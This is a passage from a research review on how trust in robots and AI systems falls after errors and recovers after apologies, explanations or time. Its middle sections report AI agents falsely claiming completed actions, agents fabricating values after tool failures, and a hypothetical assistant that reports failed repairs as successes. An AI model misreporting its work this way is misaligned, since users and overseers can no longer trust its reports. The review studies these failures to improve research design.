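In another warehouse experiment, reported in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises on 240 people. After three errors, no strategy had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises restored people's view of its benevolence but not of its ability or integrity, and denials were the least effective. In *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information news item about the experiment, Robert concludes that trust "cannot be fully restored" after three violations and repairs.

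That conclusion goes further than the design allows. As Esterwood acknowledges, participants rated trustworthiness only once, so the experiment cannot show whether a strategy worked after the first error and then stopped working, or never worked. It also cannot show whether trust would have returned if the robot had then picked fifty correct boxes. The failure to restore perceived ability is also not necessarily a bad result, because a robot that keeps picking wrong boxes is less able than one that never does.

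A smaller experiment, Esterwood and Robert's *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), measured trust before and after each error. It assigned 100 people to the four strategies or to a silent robot, with 20 in each group. With the silent robot, each error lowered trust by about one point more than the same stage of the task did with a faultless robot. The average loss did not differ significantly between the five groups after any of the three errors (p = 0.06, 0.30 and 0.77). Promises worked better for people who liked the idea of working with robots, but only after the second error. Given that inconsistency and the small groups, the finding needs repeating before anyone designs a robot around it. The scoring also counted any rise in trust as zero loss, so a message that left people more trusting than before the error got no credit for the gain.

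The same paper reviews seven earlier studies of robot apologies. Three found that apologies repaired trust, three found no effect and one found that they did harm. The kind of error does not fully explain the split, because robots gave bad advice both in studies where apologies worked and in studies where they did not. The choice of measure explains part of it. In the study that found harm, apologies lowered trust in the robot's performance but did not affect ratings of its integrity or deceitfulness, so a questionnaire about integrity alone would have shown no effect.

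People's explanations for the error may matter too. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise and then either apologised or denied it. The researchers presented the broken promise as a failure of either competence or integrity. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says the experiment showed that an apology can help when people put the failure down to a lack of competence. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf) reports a laboratory study in which people who were generally more trusting were more receptive to apologies. Two experiments with identical scripts could therefore get different averages because they recruited different people.

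A simpler reason for the disagreement may be that repair has little effect. In a meta-analysis, Esterwood and Robert pooled the results of 22 robot studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that each included a group with no repair. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that the overall effect was statistically significant but, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful". If the true effect is that small, small experiments will find a benefit in some samples, no effect in others and occasionally harm.

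Apologies and explanations did best in the meta-analysis. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) also lists explanations, apologies and promises as the most effective strategies, though promises may backfire after repeated failures. Even the most effective strategy tested can have a very small effect.

Apologies were more effective in an experiment on AI advice. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, asked 300 people to judge an AI system's labels for images. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. The system was accurate in the first phase, inaccurate in the second and accurate again in the third. Between the second and third phases, it displayed an apology, a promise to improve, a denial of fault, a notice that its model had been updated, or no message. Participants were never told the right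 answers, but they could spot errors on familiar images, such as a rectangle labelled as a circle. When the system got familiar images wrong, people also became less willing to accept its labels for unfamiliar ones.

Without any message, trust partly recovered as accuracy improved. It recovered more after a promise, more still after an apology, and least after a denial. Announcing an update raised trust above its starting level. Every group saw the same accuracy in the third phase, so the messages caused these differences. The apology may have worked because the system then improved, whereas the warehouse robot apologised and made the same mistake three boxes later.

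The success of the update message is less reassuring. If the system was only as accurate in the third phase as in the first, people had no good reason to trust it more than they did at the start. A supplier could easily send the same message after an update that fixed nothing.

### Choosing the reference point for recovery

Experimenters often report repair as a percentage:

recovery = (trust after repair − trust after failure) ÷ (reference level − trust after failure)

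The reference level is the trust that the researcher thinks the repair should restore, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the repair worked. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 university students work with a four-legged robot on tasks modelled on a building site. In one task, the robot fetched foam bricks for a small wall. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 65.3 after participants had read about the robot but not yet used it. It rose to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failed one. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6, which is about the level before use but well below the level after the successful delivery.

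Naderi and colleagues measured recovery from the peak. Trust fell 19.5 points after the failure and then rose 8.6, a recovery of 44 per cent. But trust had fallen only 8.3 points below the baseline, so measured from there, the same rise is a recovery of 104 per cent. Both calculations are correct, and a reader could call the repair less than half successful or complete depending on which one they use.

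Comparing trust after the apology with the peak shows whether the apology undid the effect of the failure, while the baseline comparison shows whether people ended up more or less trusting than they were before they met the robot. The second comparison may matter more to a company deciding whether to introduce a robot. In the second task, the robot counted bricks and reported the number. Trust was 74.2 after success, 54.1 after failure and 61.8 after the apology, a recovery of 38 per cent of the drop from the peak and 69 per cent of the drop from the original baseline.

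A percentage can also make a small difference look important. The recoveries of 44 and 38 per cent correspond to gains of 8.6 and 7.7 points, which differ by less than a point in a sample of 30. The formula can give absurd results for individuals, because someone who drops 2 points and then gains 4 has a recovery of 200 per cent. Reporting the raw scores at every stage avoids both problems.

Neither percentage measures the apology's effect, because every participant received the apology. Some people might have raised their rating anyway once the surprise of the failure had passed. The experiment by Webb and colleagues shows how much trust can return without a repair. They had 38 people play a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused a request for help halfway through. Half the players read only "I'm busy," while the others read that the robot had to help someone leave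 the building first. In both groups, the robot returned to help after 30 seconds.

Players answered a single trust question nine times during the game, on a scale from 1 to 10. With the curt refusal, average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 and ended at 6.21. With the explanation, it fell from 7.95 to 4.74 and ended at 7.89. The explained group recovered 98 per cent of its loss, but the other group recovered 51 per cent without an explanation, so about half of the explained group's recovery might have happened anyway. The explained group's trust was 1.68 points higher at the end of the game, which is the best estimate of what the explanation added.

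The players also completed a 20-item trust questionnaire before and after the game, and it gave a less favourable result. Scores fell by 6.35 points after the curt refusal and by 5.79 after the explained one. Because only the larger fall was statistically significant, Webb and colleagues treat this as further evidence that the explanation helped. But the falls differ by about half a point on a 100-point scale. A significant result in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ, and the researcher has to test the difference directly.

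The robot's refusal was also justified, and its explanation gave players a true and relevant fact, so their renewed trust was probably deserved. The robot in the construction study did not tell people why it had failed or whether it would fail again. After its apology, ratings of its warmth returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. The 14-item scale includes items on whether the robot is friendly and pleasant to interact with, so an apology can raise the score without changing anyone's expectations of the next delivery.

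Participants' willingness to continue changed more than their trust did. After one failure, 90 per cent said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task, and after two failures 63 per cent did. Over the same period, average trust at the end of each task fell only from 65.2 to 61.0.

Neither reference point shows how much trust the robot deserved. A handful of scripted successes and failures cannot establish that, so the construction study cannot show whether 57.0 or 65.6 was closer to the deserved level.

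### How common the single-session design is

De Jong observes that single sessions are the norm in research on AI-assisted decisions. Webb and colleagues write that researchers typically measure trust before and after a mission and that few have tracked it in between. Naderi and colleagues similarly criticize construction research, where most studies treat trust as static. These observations don't give a reliable percentage of studies that use a single session, and a researcher who needs one would have to classify the studies individually.

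This is a narrow base for a field that began with an interest in how trust changes. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the term "trust calibration" to early work on how people's trust adjusted to a system's reliability as they used it.

Measuring trust only once and running only one session are separate limitations. The experiments below each measured trust three to nine times, but all within a single session.

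| Experiment | People | What went wrong | Trust ratings during the study | Comparison group without a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esterwood and Robert, attitudes to robots | 100 | Three wrong boxes | 6 | Yes, silent robot |
| Esterwood and Robert, beliefs about robot minds | 400 | Three wrong boxes | 6 | Yes, silent robot |
| Pareek and colleagues | 300 | A phase of low accuracy | 3 | Yes, no message |
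| Webb and colleagues | 38 | One refusal | 9 | Yes, curt refusal |
| Naderi and colleagues | 30 | One failure in each of two tasks | 9 | No |

Repeated ratings show the order in which trust fell and rose, which a single rating at the end cannot, but they do not show whether the final level lasted until the next day.

### Why the results may not hold outside the laboratory

Participants in a short experiment are new to both the machine and its repair messages. The baseline of 65.3 in the construction study came from people who had only read about the robot, so it measured an expectation. Someone who has used a machine for a year has far more evidence to weigh against one error. De Jong warns that prompts meant to make people think may lose their effect as users learn to click through them. An apology could also lose its effect with repetition, because a programmer who has read it forty times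 may no longer notice it.

The stakes in these experiments are usually invented. In the 400-person warehouse experiment, participants earned a point for approving a correct box or catching a wrong one, and the highest scorers received a $5 bonus. Someone who checked every box carefully would have scored ten points whether or not the robot made errors. Trust still fell, so people evidently judged the robot on more than how its errors affected their score. But the experiment provides little evidence about how trust changes when someone has lost a day's work or failed to pay 200 employees. *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction* notes that researchers often define trust in terms of vulnerability and then overlook vulnerability's role. Real losses could make trust fall further, or make people check more regardless of how much they trust the machine, so the direction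 of the bias is uncertain.

Participants may also guess what the study is about. If a trust question appears just before and just after a robot's error, and the robot's only remark in between is an apology, many people will realise that the apology is meant to affect their answer, and some will give the answer they think is expected. Random assignment does not remove this problem, because only the people who hear an apology can react to it. Researchers can ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was testing, hide the trust question among others, or record behaviour that is harder to adjust on purpose.

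In most of these experiments, participants can't choose to stop using the machine. The warehouse robot picks every box, and players in the firefighting game needed their robot to put out some of the fires. At work, an employee who has lost trust may do the job by hand or find another tool. Robert says in the university's news item that people may try to work around or bypass a robot. Requiring people to keep using the machine gives their trust a chance to recover, which it might never have in practice. Experimenters can offer a slower manual option and record who takes it, which would show more than asking people whether they would give the robot another chance.

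The final rating usually comes soon after the repair, while participants still remember the message clearly. In the construction study, average trust fell by less than a point in both tasks after a short pause for reflection. Participants aged 18 to 24 lost more of their recovered trust, but there were only 12 of them. An early measurement can also miss a benefit. In the firefighting game, the two groups gave similar ratings just after the refusal, and the benefit of explaining it appeared only later.

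### Which claims a short experiment can support

The main argument for single-session experiments is that they isolate causes. A researcher cannot ethically disrupt a real payroll to see how staff react to an apology, and would struggle to find hundreds of people who had all experienced the same failure. In a simulation, everyone encounters the same error at the same moment, and only the message varies.

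This defence covers claims that one message produced higher trust than another among these participants, in this task and at the time of measurement. It also covers comparisons between messages under equal conditions, such as Pareek and colleagues' finding that an apology did better than a denial. It does not cover claims about how long the effect lasts, how large it would be with real losses or whether people would keep using the machine. The data from the firefighting game support the conclusion that players who learned the reason for a justified refusal gave higher trust ratings about ten minutes later than players who received a curt refusal. They do not support the broader conclusion that explanations repair trust in robots.

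A weak result in a short experiment is also informative. Participants read or hear the message once, with few distractions, and answer almost immediately. If an apology barely changes their trust under those conditions, a company has little reason to expect much from it in a busy office. The delayed benefit in the firefighting game is a reason for caution, but the explanation there, unlike a bare apology, included a fact about the robot's priorities that people could compare with its later actions.

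Researchers could also learn more about calibration from short experiments than they usually do. In the warehouse task, participants approve or reject every box, so the researcher can see which wrong boxes they let through. The first repair message comes after box 3, so boxes 6 and 9 can test whether it made people less careful. With 80 people in a group, that gives 160 decisions about wrong boxes. If the apology group approved more of them than the silent group, the apology would have raised overreliance, even if it also raised trust. Matching serial numbers is so easy that almost everyone might catch every error, so the test would need a harder check, such as a damaged label or a number that differs by one digit.

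## Deciding when users learn that the machine was wrong

The result of comparing admitted failures with overclaims depends heavily on when participants learn the truth. An admission can lower trust immediately, but users count an overclaim as a success, as in the payroll case, until they learn it was false.

Suppose two coding assistants each attempt 100 repairs and fail at 20. Assistant X reports all 20 failures, while Assistant Y reports that all 100 repairs succeeded. Y's users find five of the false reports on the first day and ten more over the next month, but never find the other five. If users judge an assistant by the failures they know about, on the first day they will estimate a success rate of 80 per cent for X and 95 per cent for Y. A month later their estimate for Y will still be 85 per cent, although the true rate is 80 per cent for both. They will therefore trust X less, even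 though its reports of success are always right and only 80 per cent of Y's are.

### Four cases and what each design records

The programmer with the payroll fault could be in any of four positions.

| Case | What the user knows at first | Trust score minutes later | Trust score in a later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted failure | The repair failed | Reaction to the failure and the admission | Whether that reaction lasted |
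| Overclaim discovered in the session | The repair failed and the report was false | Reaction to both | Whether that reaction lasted |
| Overclaim discovered later | Nothing is wrong | Reaction to an apparent success | Reaction to the failure and the false report, if the user has found out by then |
| Overclaim never discovered | Nothing is wrong | Reaction to an apparent success | Reaction to an apparent success |

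A single field study can contain all four cases. Researchers cannot use questionnaires or usage logs to distinguish an undiscovered overclaim from a real success, so they need an independent check of the work and the date the user learned the result.

To isolate the effect of the false report, a researcher has to compare people who all know that the repair failed. An experiment could have four groups: a real success, an admitted failure, a false report of success exposed at once, and a false report of success exposed days later. The difference between the admitted failure and the false report exposed at once shows how the false report affects trust. The difference between early and late exposure shows the effect of delay, including the effect of any work the user has built on the broken repair. This second comparison requires both groups to rate their trust the same length of time after finding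 out.

People do report discovering errors late in real use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, assistants that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In 679 of the 6,623 failures extracted from the posts, the agent had reported actions it had not taken. One user found out only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. These counts don't measure how common such false reports are, because people post only about the ones they discover.

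The same researchers asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of 23 kinds of failure. The kinds that users rated as more severe tended to be those they expected to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Delay in noticing a failure can make matters worse. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how a hidden failure can carry over into an agent's later actions, so a user who discovers one false report may have to doubt everything that followed it.

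### Five conversations with and without outcome feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how outcome feedback affects reliance in four experiments with 1,057 people. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI model, and answered those five again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

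The table gives the percentage of people who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Outcome feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3, conversations | Yes | 67 | not tested | 21 |
| 3, conversations | No | 38 | not tested | 48 |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90 | 55 | not tested |
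| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51 | 45 | not tested |

The third experiment gives the strongest evidence on feedback, because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder by ending with the question each participant had been most confidently right about, instead of one they had been unsure about, as in the first two experiments. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to this last question. With feedback, 67 per cent of students gave in to an assistant with a perfect record, and 21 per cent to one that had been wrong all four times before. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

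All of the 67 per cent had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Feedback helped people reject the bad assistant's advice, but it also made them more likely to accept a mistake by the good one. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advice starts high and is lost, not gained. That fits the second experiment, where about 90 per cent adopted the assistant's answer without feedback, which left little room for an increase. But in the third experiment, the share who followed the always-right assistant was 29 percentage points higher with feedback than without it. Learning that an assistant was right can apparently raise reliance when people start out sure of their own answer.

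Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint naming the assistant's answer. The hints persuaded fewer people, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25 per cent followed the always-right source and 6 per cent the always-wrong one, compared with 19 and 16 per cent without it. Feedback therefore seems to work even without a conversation to build rapport. The fourth experiment gave everyone feedback and found that a good record helped AI advisers much more than human ones. The human advisers had to defend positions the researchers assigned them, and may have explained even correct answers badly.

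Rejecting a false claim did not make people warier of the assistant that made it. In the early conversations of the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, 83 per cent of people adopted the always-right assistant's answer and 53 per cent adopted the always-wrong assistant's answer. Many people resisted the wrong answers, but by the fifth conversation people relied on both assistants equally. Even with feedback, people's behaviour did not match their attitudes. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61 per cent still took its last piece of advice.

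Each participant in these studies had all five conversations in a single session, and conversations in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes. Nobody earned money for correct answers. The researchers had instructed the models to argue as persuasively as possible, so the models differed from an assistant that overclaims by mistake.

The findings still suggest that using an assistant for a long time is a poor substitute for learning whether its answers were right. A programmer who has accepted 500 repairs but learned the results of ten has only ten clear pieces of evidence about the assistant's accuracy. If the pattern holds over time, trust could be as poorly calibrated after a year with an assistant whose errors stay hidden as it was on the first day. But a year also gives errors more chances to surface, and small suspicions may build up in a way they can't over five conversations. A long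 study therefore has to record how many outcomes each person learned, as well as how many weeks they took part.

### How feedback changes reliance

Outcome feedback also changes how people use advice, sometimes for the worse. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 people across two experiments predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants first made their own predictions, then saw those of an AI system that was about 79 per cent accurate and revised their answers. In half the conditions, they then learned what the couple had decided.

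Feedback raised the weight of advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Accuracy improved less, partly because feedback made responses more extreme, and the improvement was statistically significant in only one experiment. The share of revisions that went beyond the system's prediction rose from 8 to 21 per cent, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3 to 7 per cent. People who had followed the advice and then seen it do worse than their own first guess often went against it in later cases.

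If a system gives each of ten couples a 70 per cent chance of a second date, about three should decline even if its probabilities are accurate. Users may understandably treat each refusal as an error, but doing so can lead them to abandon good advice.

Researchers who stage the discovery of an overclaim can make the assistant look worse than it is. This happens if, for example, participants learn that one repair failed but not that 19 others worked. Researchers can avoid this by revealing the results of all the repairs or of a random sample.

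### Experiments in which the machine admits a failure

Experiments on whether a machine should admit its errors often compare admission with silence about a failure that people can see. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, 54 people each solved six puzzles with a robot, taking turns to place flat pieces on a printed outline. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding one. With each participant, the robot ignored one failure, responded to another by saying that something might have gone wrong and asking for help, and named the fault in the remaining one. If that fault was a misplaced piece or a failed grip, the robot also corrected it.

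On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 6.66 after a faultless puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. When the robot had misplaced or dropped a piece, people trusted it more if it admitted the fault, either specifically or vaguely, than if it said nothing. Trust was not significantly higher after a specific admission than after a vague one. But every admission included an apology, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of admitting the fault from the effect of apologizing.

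Admitting the failure brought no significant benefit after the freeze, which some participants mistook for processing time. The paper's discussion suggests that announcing the freeze lowered trust, but the differences were not statistically significant. This possibility matters for overclaims because an admission may alert users to a failure they would otherwise have missed. Participants could see the misplaced and dropped pieces, so silence about them resembled an overclaim that users discover immediately. When users cannot see the failure, admitting it might bring no benefit or even do harm.

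In the experiment, the robot's reaction to one failure also affected trust ratings after the next. A participant who has discovered one false report may doubt every later one, so it is safer to assign each person to a machine that either always admits its failures or always overclaims.

A visible error can reduce trust even when it does no harm. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with an academic adviser. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but people trusted the adviser less, and were less willing to return, if the adviser had first overlooked an invalid course. The adviser in this simulation was a human expert, sometimes with AI support, so the result may not carry over to machines, although admitting a machine's error exposes a failure in much the same way.

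In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people evaluated 18 AI responses in one sitting. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare.

People also rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that never refused. They may have had little reason to rate them higher, since the refusing systems still gave false answers. Users may also be more forgiving of a machine that tries and then admits failure than of one that refuses to try. But a company that chose between assistants by approval ratings could easily end up with one that guesses instead of refusing.

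Telling people that an AI's answer is uncertain does not reliably make them check it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more. Marking the uncertainty of relations stated in an answer did not change agreement, but people clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

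The robot and refusal experiments each lasted one session. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that perceptions may change over time, but its controlled experiment showed each person only one response. Researchers have also given hedged estimates to gig drivers, but the single-session experiments cannot show whether people who initially lose trust in an assistant that admits its failures regain that trust within a month.

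### Staging a late discovery

An experimenter needs the same failure to produce an admission in one group and an overclaim in another. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool failed, the AI agent depending on it stated a value it did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on its instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the agent received an error signal, and adding one sentence about a failure state to the instructions cut it to about a tenth. A researcher could therefore create the two groups realistically by letting the same tool fail for everyone and varying only the signal. Most failures would still not produce an overclaim, so a researcher who needs one at a fixed moment has to script it.

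Scripting a false report means deceiving participants. Jones and colleagues stated in their consent form that the study required some deception, warned participants that the adviser might be wrong, and afterwards gave them the correct answer to every question they had seen. The robot experiment used only failures that could not hurt anyone or damage anything.

A delayed discovery needs more care, because participants go home believing something false. For the payroll task, the researcher could supply a program with invented employees and have participants run it when they return several days later, so that nobody goes unpaid. The consent form can tell every group, in the same words, that the assistant's reports may be wrong and that the researchers will withhold some information until the end. This warning may make people check more than they would at work, but it will not favour any group.

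Participants who drop out before discovering the overclaim also need to learn the truth, so the researcher should arrange at the start how to reach them. No experiment should leave participants permanently unaware of an overclaim, so "never discovered" has to mean that the participant had not found out by the last measurement.

A researcher can avoid deception by using an assistant's real errors and randomly choosing when to reveal test results. Some programmers would get the results the same evening and others at the end of the week. This is acceptable only for work that can wait. If a test reveals a fault that could harm someone in the meantime, the researcher has to disclose it immediately. These early disclosures would remove the most serious failures from the delayed group, so the analysis should also exclude equally serious failures from the same-evening group.

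### Recording whether anyone noticed

Asking people is the simplest way to find out whether they noticed an error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI-generated explanation of a moral judgement and asked whether the explanation contained a factual or logical error.

| Explanation | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
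| No error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Some of the apparent detections were probably guesses, since 15.5 per cent of participants reported an error in a sound explanation. Detection sensitivity (d′) was about 0.75 for missing steps and 1.5 for contradictions. The average of 2.86 after a missing step combines people who saw a problem with a majority who reported none, so it reveals little about how either group reacted. More confident wording in the explanation reduced detection without changing trust, so a study that asked only about trust would have missed the effect.

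Asking people about errors can cause them to discover errors. Park and colleagues asked about errors before asking about trust, which may have led some people to look for faults they would otherwise have missed. To measure trust in ordinary use, it is better to ask about trust first, then ask an open question about how the task went, and then ask about specific errors. If participants are coming back, the researcher can ask only a random subset about errors at each visit.

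Open questions miss many of the failures users have experienced. When Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 participants to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After reading example scenarios, at least one participant reported having experienced each kind. Excessive flattery or apology was familiar to 81 per cent of those asked about it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A checklist after the open question would recover some of these cases, and including in it a failure that never happened would show how many people tick boxes by mistake.

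People can also notice a problem and blame themselves. When the robot put a puzzle piece in the wrong place, one participant thought they had misread the puzzle. A useful record therefore shows separately whether and when the person noticed a problem, blamed the machine, and realised that its report was false.

Logs of what users open and test can help show when they discovered an error, but how much people check varies with the setting. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports a source-clicking rate of 63.8 per cent in one study and 25.8 per cent in the later online experiment. A low discovery rate may therefore reflect little checking in that setting rather than a well-hidden error.

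Excluding people who missed the error would weaken the random assignment, because far more people miss it after an overclaim than after an admission. For the main comparison, researchers should keep everyone in their assigned group and report the share who noticed the error alongside the result.

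## Placing errors and measurements in time

Even when every participant notices an error, its effect on trust can look lasting or temporary depending on when the error occurs and when researchers measure trust. *The Development of Overtrust* describes a simulated 28-day jungle trip with a robot that fed a pet. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.0 at the start to 7.8 after three weeks, then fell to 3.4 when the robot malfunctioned in the fourth week. That was the last rating, so the malfunction looks very damaging, but the study can't show whether trust would have recovered.

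In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) measured trust repeatedly while 20 people rode in a simulated automated car that swerved into the next lane twice early in a 15-minute drive. Trust fell after the first swerve, was already rising 10 seconds after the second ended, and recovered fully before the end of the drive. If the researchers had stopped measuring after the first swerve, their result would have resembled that of the jungle study.

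### Trust rated after every trial

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an early experiment of this kind, which Lee and Moray ran in 1992. Participants operated a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run by hand or leave to an automatic controller. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten as training, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

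*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a dissertation on four experiments with a simulated plant, found that the effects of both brief and continuing faults on trust were spread over several trials. Lee and Moray's statistical model predicts trust after each trial from trust after the previous one, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. A fault in the model therefore also has a lasting effect, lowering later ratings even after the pump is working again, because each rating depends partly on the one before. The model measures time in trials, not hours, so it does not account for the nights between sessions or for first impressions that people carry from one day to the next.

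Two errors at the same point in a session can also have different effects. Yang and colleagues had 75 people complete 40 memory trials with an automated aid and rate their trust after each one. Failures lowered trust more than successes raised it, and a failure lowered it more when the person's final answer was also wrong. A success raised trust more when the person's own first answer had been wrong. An error that participants can easily correct may therefore lower trust less than one that leaves them with the wrong answer, regardless of when it occurs.

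### The Beta model of loss and recovery

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple model that shows how much of a result can come from the schedule alone. It takes its name from the beta distribution, a probability curve that runs from 0 to 1. The model summarises a person's experience of a machine in two numbers, a for good experience and b for bad:

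trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed success weight to a, and each failure adds a fixed failure weight to b.

Suppose a programmer starts with a = 8 and b = 2, which gives a trust of 0.80, and that the success weight is 1 and the failure weight is 4. One failed repair raises b to 6, and trust falls to 8 ÷ 14, or 0.57. After five successful repairs, trust is 13 ÷ 19, or 0.68. After sixteen, it is back to 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80. A researcher would therefore find a 12-point loss of trust after five successful repairs but no loss after sixteen.

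If both weights were 1, this would be the probability rule that Biswas and colleagues used to judge how far people should revise their estimates. The same failure would lower trust only to 0.73, and four successes would restore it. The failure would still lower trust by 0.07, while a success would have raised it by only 0.02. When trust is already high, a stronger reaction to failures than to successes therefore does not by itself show that people give failures too much weight.

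After many trials the starting values stop mattering, and trust settles at a level that depends on the machine's reliability, r, and the two weights:

long-run trust = (r × success weight) ÷ [r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight]

If an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, the programmer's trust ends at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 4), or 0.50. If we read trust as an estimate of accuracy, that is 30 percentage points too low. The assistant would have to be right about 94 per cent of the time to hold this programmer's trust at 0.80.

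A full recovery after one error therefore does not imply that trust is calibrated. The programmer got back to 0.80 because sixteen repairs in a row succeeded, and an assistant that is right 80 per cent of the time has about a 3 per cent chance of such a run. When an experimenter scripts one error and then lets the machine perform perfectly, participants get a chance to recover that users of the real machine would seldom have.

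In this model, the final level of trust depends on the number of successes and failures but not on their order. The table shows what happens if the same programmer sees 20 repairs, one of which fails.

| | Failure on repair 3 | Failure on repair 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust just before the failure | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Trust just after it | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 ratings | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Trust after repair 20 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

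The early failure looks much worse in the rating that follows it and in the session average, but a questionnaire at the end would show no difference. The programmer weighs failures the same way in both columns.

### Early errors compared with late ones

Earlier experiments conflict on whether early or late failures do more harm, and Ebinger and colleagues attribute this to the measures used. One study used a questionnaire after the interaction and found late failures worse, perhaps because people remembered them best. Another added up ratings taken during the interaction and found early failures worse. Ebinger and colleagues object that such a total captures the drop in ratings after an early failure, but too few ratings follow a late failure to capture the same drop. The session averages in the table differ for that reason.

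Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, had 208 people evaluate each of 14 legal cases before and after receiving algorithmic advice. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors and soon recovered in both groups. Reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and also recovered. The researchers suggest that a period of good performance builds trust and makes people more tolerant of an occasional error. This fits the smaller late drop in the Beta model, although a late error in a series of 14 cases leaves little time to see how well the recovery holds.

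*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that late errors harm trust more than early ones. In the study, 364 people reviewed 14 images with an AI classifier, either as military operators looking for security risks or as social media moderators protecting children. For most participants, the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. The rest saw no errors. Everyone rated their trust once, on a five-point scale, after the final image. Average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last.

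Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors are especially damaging when the stakes are high. Their evidence on severity is stronger than their evidence on timing. In the military task, trust was significantly lower after a severe final error than after a mild error or none. But they do not list a significant difference between a severe error on the first image and one on the last, the comparison that would isolate timing.

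In the content moderation task, none of the differences was significant, but the 16 groups had only about 23 people each, so the comparisons could have missed an effect of timing. Moderators who saw a severe error last still gave ratings about half a point lower than the corresponding group without errors. People who saw the error first also had more chance to regain trust, because they then saw 13 correct classifications, while those who saw it last saw none.

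Ebinger and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the ratings just before and just after a failure. Trust fell by an average of 31 per cent in the 20 drivers whose car failed early and 35 per cent in the 20 whose car failed late, not a significant difference. But the groups were small, and a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the true early fall could have been anywhere from 12 percentage points larger than the late one to 19 points smaller. All the drivers had completed two earlier drives, so even the early failure came after about half an hour of automated driving. The researchers tried to limit the effect of this experience by telling the drivers that each drive used a different version of the system.

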